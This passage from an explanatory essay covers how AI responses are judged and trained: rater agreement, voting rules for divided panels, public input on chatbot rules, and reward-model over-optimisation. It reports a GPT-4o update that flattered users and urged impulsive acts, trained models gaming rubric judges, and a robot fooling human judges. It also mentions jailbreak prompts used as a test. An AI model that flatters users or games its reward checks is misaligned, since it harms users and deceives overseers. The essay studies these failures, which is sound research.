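| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

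The automated scores imply that undesired responses fell by 89, 61 and 94 percent. These figures and the clinicians' figures start from different models, so comparing them does not show that the automated judge scored more generously than the clinicians. OpenAI's headline figure of 65 to 80 percent differs from both sets because it is an estimate based on recent use of ChatGPT.

Experts agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of responses, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. This is raw agreement on whether a response was desirable or undesirable. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if the experts used each label half the time, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they called 80 percent of responses desirable.

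The cause of the disagreement affects how to interpret the improvement. Suppose 40 percent of the old model's responses and 10 percent of the new one's were truly undesirable, a fall of 75 percent. If each expert mislabelled a random 14 percent of responses, two experts would agree 76 percent of the time. They would measure rates of about 43 and 21 percent, a fall of only 50 percent, so random errors would make the improvement look smaller than it was. If the experts instead had different standards, the new model might be much better by some standards and hardly better by others. OpenAI's announcement gives no results for individual experts, so readers cannot tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

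### Why the results differ

With all factors pooled, alpha was 0.147 in the psychiatrists' study and 0.77 in the VERA-MH validation. The two studies used different versions of alpha, but that explains little of the gap, because Bentley and colleagues got similar results when they took the order of the ratings into account.

An automatic rule in VERA-MH seems to have had little effect on measured agreement. If a clinician decides that a user showed no sign of risk, the form fills in "not relevant" on the other four dimensions, so one shared judgement can count as five agreements. Because this could have inflated agreement, Bentley and colleagues repeated the analysis without the automatic ratings. Alpha stayed between 0.76 and 0.81 in this check and the one that took account of order.

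Differences in how much the replies varied in quality probably explain more. The VERA-MH clinicians used all four ratings often, and no rating made up more than 34 percent. The psychiatrists gave average scores of about 4 or more on the two harm factors, which left less variation between replies to agree about. In an extreme example from *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, alpha was negative for four models that never left the first stage of recognition, although raters agreed most on those models. But a lack of variation cannot explain why A gave a reply 4 for boundaries and C gave it 2.

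Merging categories can also make agreement look better. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians score 267 replies from 1 to 5, then merged the scores into "inadequate" (1 or 2) and "adequate" (3 to 5). All three clinicians agreed 96 percent of the time. But most replies were good, with average scores of 4.26 before an automated revision and 4.69 after it. If each clinician had called a random 1.4 percent of the replies inadequate, all three would still have agreed on about 96 percent. The paper also reports that at least two of the three clinicians agreed in every case, but this is unavoidable when three people choose between two categories.

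The difference between listed behaviours and broad scales probably affects how much raters agree. A clinician using the VERA-MH form can look for a direct question about suicide, while a psychiatrist scoring empathy has to weigh the whole reply. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, which suggests that B scored both from one general impression. But the VERA-MH clinicians also shared an employer and received feedback between batches, so we can't tell from the existing data how much the form contributed to their agreement.

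An experiment could separate these explanations. Spring Health's clinicians and a group of outside psychiatrists would judge the same conversations, half of each group using the VERA-MH form and half the broad scales. If the form were responsible, clinicians using it would agree with each other more than those using the scales, in both groups. If the common employer were responsible, Spring Health's clinicians would agree with each other more than the outsiders did, whichever method they used.

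## Reaching a verdict when the panel is divided

Some disagreements remain even after the panel gets better instructions. Psychiatrists with different outlooks may never agree on whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, but the developer still has to decide whether it will. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for combining judgements. Different rules can produce different winners from the same judgements, as in the 2021 Minecraft contest, so choosing a rule means deciding whose objections matter.

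### One split, six rules

In the earlier example, a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Reply X offers practical comfort and doesn't mention faith. Reply Y offers less advice but asks whether the user has a religious or other community to turn to. Of the people who might send this message, 80 percent are secular and 20 percent are religious. The table shows how many of them approve of each reply.

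| Reply | Secular users | Religious users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The evaluator has at least six ways to settle the matter.

| Rule | Winner | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | X | Everyone's vote counts equally, however strongly they feel |
| Highest mean | X | Gains for some people can make up for losses to others |
| Required minimum for every group | Y | No group should have to accept a reply that most of its members dislike |
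| Report the whole distribution | None | The people who use the results should make the choice |
| Different replies for different users | X for secular users, Y for religious users | Users don't need to share a standard |
| Deliberation and a second vote | Depends on the discussion | Considered views matter more than first reactions |

The majority and the mean agree here because the judgements are yes or no. People who approve only of X outnumber those who approve only of Y by 4 percent of the panel, so X wins the vote if everyone else abstains. The two rules can differ when raters give scores. If six people give X a 4 and Y a 3, and four people give X a 1 and Y a 4, X wins the vote by six to four, but Y has the higher mean, 3.4 to 2.8. The mean reflects how strongly people feel, but only if a point means the same to every rater. Raters can also gain influence over the mean by exaggerating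 their scores.

The mean also depends on who is on the panel. X leads only if secular users make up more than 75 percent of it. An evaluator who recruited equal numbers from both groups and forgot to reweight the results would find 50 percent approval for X and 70 percent for Y.

A minimum for every group protects religious users, but a strict version can reject a reply that nearly everyone approves of. Suppose a third reply pleased all the secular users and 69 percent of the religious ones. An evaluator who always chose the reply with the highest approval in its least satisfied group would still pick Y, at 70 percent, although the new reply would please 94 percent of people overall. A more sensible rule is to require, say, 50 percent approval in every group and then choose the reply with the highest mean approval among those that pass. Even this rule becomes unreliable when there are many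 groups with few raters in each. If an evaluator recruits ten raters from each of 20 groups, and 70 percent of every group truly approves, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one group will fall below the minimum by chance.

Sending X to secular users and Y to religious users would please 86 percent of people, more than either reply alone. But the chatbot would have to know which users are religious. If it guessed wrong for one user in five in each group, only 58 percent of religious users would approve, fewer than if everyone received Y. Asking users avoids this problem. But separate replies don't resolve the disagreement when a reply affects people other than the user, as when someone asks for help writing political propaganda.

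### Majorities that go in a circle

With three or more options, a majority vote may have no winner at all. Suppose 100 raters rank replies A, B and C.

| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 32 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 67 to 33, because the 35 raters in the top row and the 32 in the bottom row prefer it. B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Every rater has a consistent ranking, but the majority's choices form a cycle. Giving each reply a single score cannot represent these choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

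The economist Kenneth Arrow published a general result about this problem in 1951. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. It states that no such rule can handle every possible combination of rankings and also meet these three conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders those two.
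- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority votes between pairs meet all three conditions, but as the cycle shows, they don't always produce a ranking. An evaluator who needs a ranking every time must give up one condition, usually the second.

A panel's judgements can still be useful despite the theorem, and some rules can still be better than others. With only two options, a majority vote works. It also works when the options lie on a line, such as from most cautious to most permissive, and each rater likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. In that case cycles cannot occur, apart from complications with ties. The theorem covers only rankings, so it does not apply to averaging scores, but averaging assumes that different people's scores are comparable. An evaluator can check for cycles by tabulating the result for every pair before fitting a single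 scale to the data.

### The voting rule inside preference learning

Developers who train a reward model on paired judgements usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one strength. They may not realise that they are also choosing a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this method ranks options by Borda count when the data leave out "hidden context", their term for missing information that affects people's choices, such as who the rater is or what the rater thought the instructions meant.

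An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. With three options, this gives the same order as awarding 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. In the example above, A gets 102 points, B gets 101 and C gets 97. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair would therefore rank A first. It would predict that about 52 percent of raters prefer A to C, but only 35 percent do.

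The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. Real training doesn't meet these conditions exactly, so the Borda count only approximates what a reward model learns.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 point to every other student, who finds it annoying. If 20 percent of students have low incomes, including it brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points. But in 80 percent of the comparisons, the student prefers the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

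More comparisons would not fix this, because each one records which reply a person preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always use such data to rank the options correctly by average benefit. Preference learning gets the ranking right when the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every option. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because income affects how much people value information about the grant in particular.

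A Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three replies, A wins by one point. If six of the raters who put B first and A last pretended that C was their favourite, C would beat A by 103 points to 102, and these raters would get their second choice instead of their last. The paid raters in most evaluations have little reason to do this, but people voting on how a widely used chatbot should behave might have one.

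Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that hidden differences matter. They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and they did not give the model labels for the two halves. The responses themselves accounted for 0.89 of the variation in the model's scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the combined data. This drop shows that the model had detected the conflict between the two aims.

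The researchers then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25 percent of the prompts. One of the new models did so for 32 percent when the researchers used its average predictions, but for 13 percent when they used the bottom end of each predicted range. The same model picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the standard model.

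The improvement therefore came from a cautious rule for using the range. Judging a response by the bottom of its range nearly gives the harshest critics a veto, which makes sense for bomb-making instructions but not for replies about faith. The method also can't identify the critics. The hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people.

### Choosing a jury

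An evaluator who wants to know who objects can model the raters individually. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this for toxic comments. A developer specifies who should fill 12 jury seats, such as six women and six men. The program predicts how every rater in the dataset would score a new comment, draws many juries that fit the specification, and averages the predicted scores within each one. The verdict is the median of these averages. The developer can also see how often juries of the same make-up would have reached a different verdict, and the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the original verdict.

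The jury's makeup can decide the result. If a jury of ten secular and two religious members judged the two replies to the grieving user, expected approval would be 77 percent for X and 70 percent for Y. With eight secular and four religious members, expected approval for X would fall to 63 percent and Y would win.

Gordon and colleagues trained their jury learning program on the same online comments that Homan and colleagues later used for simulations. Five people had scored each comment from 0 to 4. The program's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard program that makes one prediction per comment. A version that knew the raters' demographic groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning about individuals. The standard program's average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian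 raters. Jury learning almost closed this gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62.

The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-white jurors in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. The moderators' juries changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments. This shows that the composition of the jury matters in practice, but not that the new verdicts were better. The jurors never see the new comments. The program predicts each juror's votes from a few of that juror's ratings, usually about 20, and jurors have no chance to object if a prediction is wrong.

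### Asking the public to write the rules

A developer can ask people which rules a chatbot should follow instead of combining judgements of individual replies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. The experiment built on constitutional AI, which trains a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles.

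The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, and who had some familiarity with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They proposed 1,127 statements, 275 of which remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

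consensus score = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

If there are more groups, the formula multiplies all their shares. For the replies to the grieving user, X would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and Y would score 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Multiplying makes it hard for a statement to succeed if one group rejects it, but doesn't give that group an absolute veto.

The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, the score when 85 percent of each of two groups agree. They chose this cut-off to give the public's constitution 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, not because 0.72 represents enough consent. The score also depends on the number of groups. If Polis had found five, 85 percent agreement in each would have produced a score of only 0.44.

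*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. It is right that most participants had to support a principle, but the formula stops the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one. The objection is stronger for minorities too small or scattered for Polis to identify as a group, because their votes are counted as part of a larger group's total. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that the process has no formal guarantees, and suggests treating the choice of a constitution like an election with several winners. Some rules for such elections would entitle a fifth of the voters to roughly a fifth of the principles. The result might then contain principles that contradict each other, whereas Huang and colleagues' method tends to leave out whatever divides people.

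The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The models performed almost identically in mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them about equally helpful. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test.

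However, its answers to political survey questions matched Americans' opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model's did, for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People who want a chatbot to be impartial may not want it to share their views, so a close match to public opinion would be a poor test of success. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to decide what to do when principles conflicted.

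For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge examples instead of voting on rules. For each of up to 20 prompts, participants ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The participants and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

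Researchers and an AI model turned these gaps into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some of them, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. The project also focused on preferences that participants shared, and left most of the problem of a divided panel for later.

In *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers returned to the disagreements in the same survey and released the participants' own criteria for good responses to 986 prompts (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary, while another is that it should give the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible and highly rated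 criteria per prompt, and includes neither of these. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

The researchers tested both versions on 140 prompts with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60 percent of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one, the scores matched its order for about 75 percent of pairs. The criteria therefore predict the group's combined ranking better than an individual's preferences.

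The short version, which drops the conflicting criteria, predicted preferences as well as the full one. This is weak evidence that little is lost by dropping them, because the three responses to each prompt were the crowd's original favourite and two rewrites of it. A fairer test would use responses that divide people, such as one with the Islamic context and one without.

### Deliberation and a second vote

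All these methods take people's views as they are. Deliberation can change those views, and it can also change the options, because people may think of a reply that nobody had offered them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator meant to write a statement that a divided group could endorse.

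A group of about five people discussed a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system held a simulated election to choose the drafts that people would see.
3. The participants ranked these drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner.
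4. The system wrote new versions using the criticisms, and the participants voted again.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups and appointed one member of each as mediator, with a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the system's statement 56 percent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced mediator. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first version 64 to 68 percent of the time.

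Opinions also moved closer together. Within each group, the larger side's lead on a question grew by about 8 percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. But those groups didn't hold a discussion either, so the experiment can't show whether the AI works better than ordinary conversation. Opinions converged to a similar extent when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the benefit comes from mediation in general.

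A mediator that aims for agreement might ignore the minority. Tessler and colleagues used the wording of the statements to estimate how much weight minority opinions received. Minorities made up 29 percent of groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36, more than their proportional share, in the statements revised in response to criticisms. Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

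The researchers repeated the process with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one had no expert witnesses, and the system could not check facts, so nothing in the process would have corrected a mistake that the whole group shared.

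The philosophical objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. When they do, an evaluator should treat the endorsement as support for the description, not for any decision about what to do.

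Panels are also limited by who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when AI was involved, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. A panel that uses AI could therefore lack the people most likely to object to a chatbot's behaviour. Other people don't have the time. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, since human attention limits how many can join. This has the same weakness as jury learning, because the verdict depends on how well a program predicts what each person would say.

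### Popularity, correctness and legitimacy

A majority can be wrong, as when most of the radiologists on a panel misread a scan. How often this happens depends on how accurate the raters are. If 11 people judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, their majority will be right 75 percent of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's accuracy to 40 percent, the majority will be right only 25 percent of the time.

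Moral questions may also have correct answers, so a majority could be wrong about them. The usual reply is that a developer still has to choose some rule while people disagree, and needs a fair way to do it. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the aim should be to find principles that "are widely held to be fair", not to discover the true moral theory and program it into a machine. People may accept a result they dislike if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

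This is a good reason for a company not to impose its own answer on a contested question. It doesn't show that the public's answer is true, and it doesn't justify an unfair process. A vote in which 80 percent of people decide how a chatbot may insult the other 20 percent would be popular and would treat every vote equally, but the minority would have no reason to accept it. Some protections must therefore be in place before the vote, and people will disagree about those too.

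The experiments so far also fall short of the standard set in the reply. Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI projects had no power to make either company adopt the results. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten OpenAI-funded projects on public participation and suggests that other forms of participation might need to come from outside the technology industry. Coyne's condition for giving a representative panel real authority was that developers agree to be bound by it; without that agreement, the panel only gives advice.

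Governments that build their own models may have a stronger claim to legitimacy. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public help write and repeatedly revise such a model's constitution, and argues that this would have a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI cannot claim. But a mandate to build a national model does not imply consent to every principle in it. The government would still have to decide whom to invite, how to count their votes, and what to do about people who are outvoted every time.

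## Training and testing against a stand-in for the panel

Training a system to please a panel takes far more judgements than a panel can give. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories. At each step, the model wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts and learned from verdicts on which story in each pair was better. A typical run lasted about 460 steps, or 88,000 pairs. If a person needed five minutes to read and compare two stories, the verdicts would take over 7,000 hours, and training would have to pause at every step to wait for them.

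Developers therefore use two kinds of stand-in for the panel. Reward models learn to predict human judgements, while model judges usually follow written instructions. Some systems are both, including the ones that judged these stories, which were language models with extra training on preferences.

### From paired judgements to a reward

A well-known early example is a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes joint work with DeepMind, gives the procedure:

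1. The robot starts by moving at random.
2. A person watches two short clips of it and picks the one that is closer to a backflip.
3. A program looks for the reward function that best explains all the person's choices so far.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the robot to earn more of this reward.
5. The person judges new clips, chosen from the pairs about which the program is least certain, and the cycle repeats.

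The person spent less than an hour on this, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a backflip they thought much less elegant. The method still depends on what the judges can see. When the robot hand described earlier fooled people by hovering in front of an object, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth.

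Developers of chatbots use the same idea with written responses. The reward model gives each response a score, which serves as its strength in the Bradley–Terry model, so the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing the loss, which for each comparison is:

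loss = −ln P(the choice the rater made)

Suppose the reward model scores two replies about quitting a job at 1.2 and 0.2. It predicts a 73 percent chance that a rater will prefer the first. The loss is 0.31 if the rater prefers the first and 1.31 if the rater prefers the second. In the second case, training will move the two scores closer together or reverse their order.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce responses with high predicted scores. To stop it from changing too much, the developer usually subtracts a penalty:

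objective = average predicted score − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting version. It is the average, over the new version's responses, of ln(new probability / old probability). If the new version were ten times as likely as the old one to give each of its responses, KL would be ln 10, or about 2.3. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to where it started.

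A simpler method is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The chatbot doesn't change, but a larger n makes it more likely that it will write a response that the reward model overrates and therefore picks.

### The true score rises and then falls

Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so hard that its score keeps rising while performance on the actual goal stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against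 one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is not the penalty weight above). If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 responses, and returns to its starting level at d = 4. With reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

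Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but collecting four times as many helped a lot. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random mistakes in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall. If the predicted score were the true score plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the predicted score would be real, so the true score would still rise. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must be of another kind. For example, the reward model might consistently overrate some unusual type of response that the chatbot learns to produce.

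### Whether the curve holds for current systems

The same rise and fall appears in methods that skip the reward model and train a chatbot directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the true score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons to find out how much the gold score can improve for a given amount of data. The best possible gain was roughly proportional to √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. More data therefore helps very slowly. If the gain followed √ln M exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 percent.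 The formula also suggests raising the limit on KL by only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in comparisons. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

A stand-in that does well on a fixed test can still be a poor guide for training, as the Minecraft team NotYourRL found with its reward model. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned in writing before choosing a story with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but training against the verdict-only judges produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons, as scored by a larger gold model.

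One writer trained against a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a writer trained against a model with no extra training as a judge was rated 542. These results depend heavily on the gold model, which was trained on Reddit votes and matched 79 percent of the votes on new pairs. It was also a verdict-only model from the same family as the judges, so it may have shared some of the verdict-only judges' mistakes. A limited check with a different gold model was inconclusive.

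### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

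The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI does not report results for a version without the new reward, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

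OpenAI had mixed evidence before the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI's Model Spec discourages but its release tests didn't cover. OpenAI decided that the testers' unease wasn't enough to hold back an update that users seemed to like, and later called this the wrong decision.

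The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial with users included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures, and OpenAI had just added the same signal as a reward, so the trial was not an independent check on the training. Training on approval should raise approval whether or not the answers improve. A user who longs to quit their job may well give a thumbs-up to "Yes, quit", which met all the request criteria in the earlier example but none of the long-term ones. Finding out whether such replies harm people over time requires evidence from later in their lives.

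The testers noticed something that didn't appear in the other evidence, but this doesn't show that a developer should always follow such hunches. Companies rarely publish accounts of testers who were uneasy about an update that turned out fine.

OpenAI said it would now block a release over problems with behaviour even when its metrics were good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing and an early trial for volunteers. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI does not explain in either account how serious the testers' doubts must be to stop a release.

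### Rubric scores as rewards

A thumbs-up doesn't show what the user liked. Developers can be more specific by rewarding a model for meeting the criteria in a rubric, with a model judge deciding which ones it has met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate the reward much like a HealthBench score, dividing the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. Their model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

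GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, judged responses during training. Every 20 steps, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, grade responses to a separate set of health questions. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per word, which is too expensive for grading every training response. Both judges' scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent and began to fall, while the training judge's kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

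A judge that was always too generous by the same amount could not produce this pattern, because its score would rise and fall with the stronger judge's. The stronger judge might have scored the responses more harshly as the model's style changed, but Yang and colleagues also found that the responses had become more uniform and template-like.

They reduced the fall by leaving out a random third to half of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them. On science questions, this raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent. But the ordinary method had peaked at 67.5 percent, so stopping training at that peak would have helped more.

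In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the training judge's errors by having three stronger models check the criteria it newly marked as met at each checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39 percent of these judgments early in medical training and 65 percent later. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

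The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Sometimes the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, which would be like accepting one reason when the job-advice rubric asks for two. It also credited points that the response only implied, and accepted on-topic statements that did not make the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports an extreme version, in which judges gave high scores for information that was missing altogether. In that study, too, the training reward rose while stronger judges found that responses met less of the rubric.

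A better judge cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even after training with the stronger judge, judge models that used the rubric rated the trained model's responses above the original model's, while judge models without the rubric did the reverse. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly gave credit for including things, so adding more tended to raise the score.

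*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a small model on creative writing and did have people judge the result. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of responses, in random order, and preferred the trained model's writing to the original's 70.5 percent of the time. All three agreed on 70.8 percent of the pairs, so if there were no ties, two annotators agreed about 81 percent of the time on average. This is good evidence that training improved the writing. But the annotators compared the trained model only with its starting point, so the results can't show whether a version from partway through training was better still.

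### Comparing answers with a fixed set of references

A model judge can also compare answers instead of scoring them. In *ArenaRL* (2026), a model makes several attempts at a task, a judge ranks them, and each attempt gets a reward based on its rank. With five attempts, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The best attempt always gets 1, even if all five are terrible. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar method and warns that its rewards therefore cannot show whether the model is improving.

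*Tournament Style RL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids this by using the same opponents throughout. Before training, the developers collect a small set of reference answers that range from poor to good, and rank them. An automatic judge then compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With ten references, an answer that beats seven earns 0.7, and one mistaken verdict changes the reward by only 0.1. In the 2022 Minecraft contest, the human players and the random agent did the same job by giving the ranking a fixed top and bottom.

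The method produced better results than existing ones on four subjective tasks, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons. However, fixed references don't correct a judge's consistent bias. A judge biased toward long answers will prefer a long answer to every shorter reference. Once a model beats all the references, it scores 1 on everything and has nothing more to learn from them until someone adds harder ones.

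The table shows who judged the final results in these studies.

| Study | Reward during training | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Small reward model | Larger reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | Small reward model | Larger reward model |
| Raychev and colleagues | Small model judge | Larger model judge |
| Yang and colleagues | Rubric, scored by a cheap model | Stronger model |
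| Mahmoud and colleagues | Rubric, scored by a cheap or a strong model | Three stronger models |
| *MetaRubric* | Rubric, scored by a cheap model | Stronger models |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | Rubric scores | Models and three professional annotators |
| *Tournament Style RL* | Wins against fixed references | Blind comparisons by people |

None of the studies that found a rise and fall used people to measure it, so the evidence that people would see the same fall is indirect. It depends on how well the stronger judges match human opinion. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their three judges against human graders and found that the judges agreed with the graders about as well as people usually agree with one another on such tasks.

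### Validating a model judge

Before relying on a model judge, an evaluator should compare it with people:

1. Collect fresh responses from the current version of the system, covering every kind of task on which the judge will be used.
2. Have several people judge each response. They should not have supplied the judge's training data or written its rubric.
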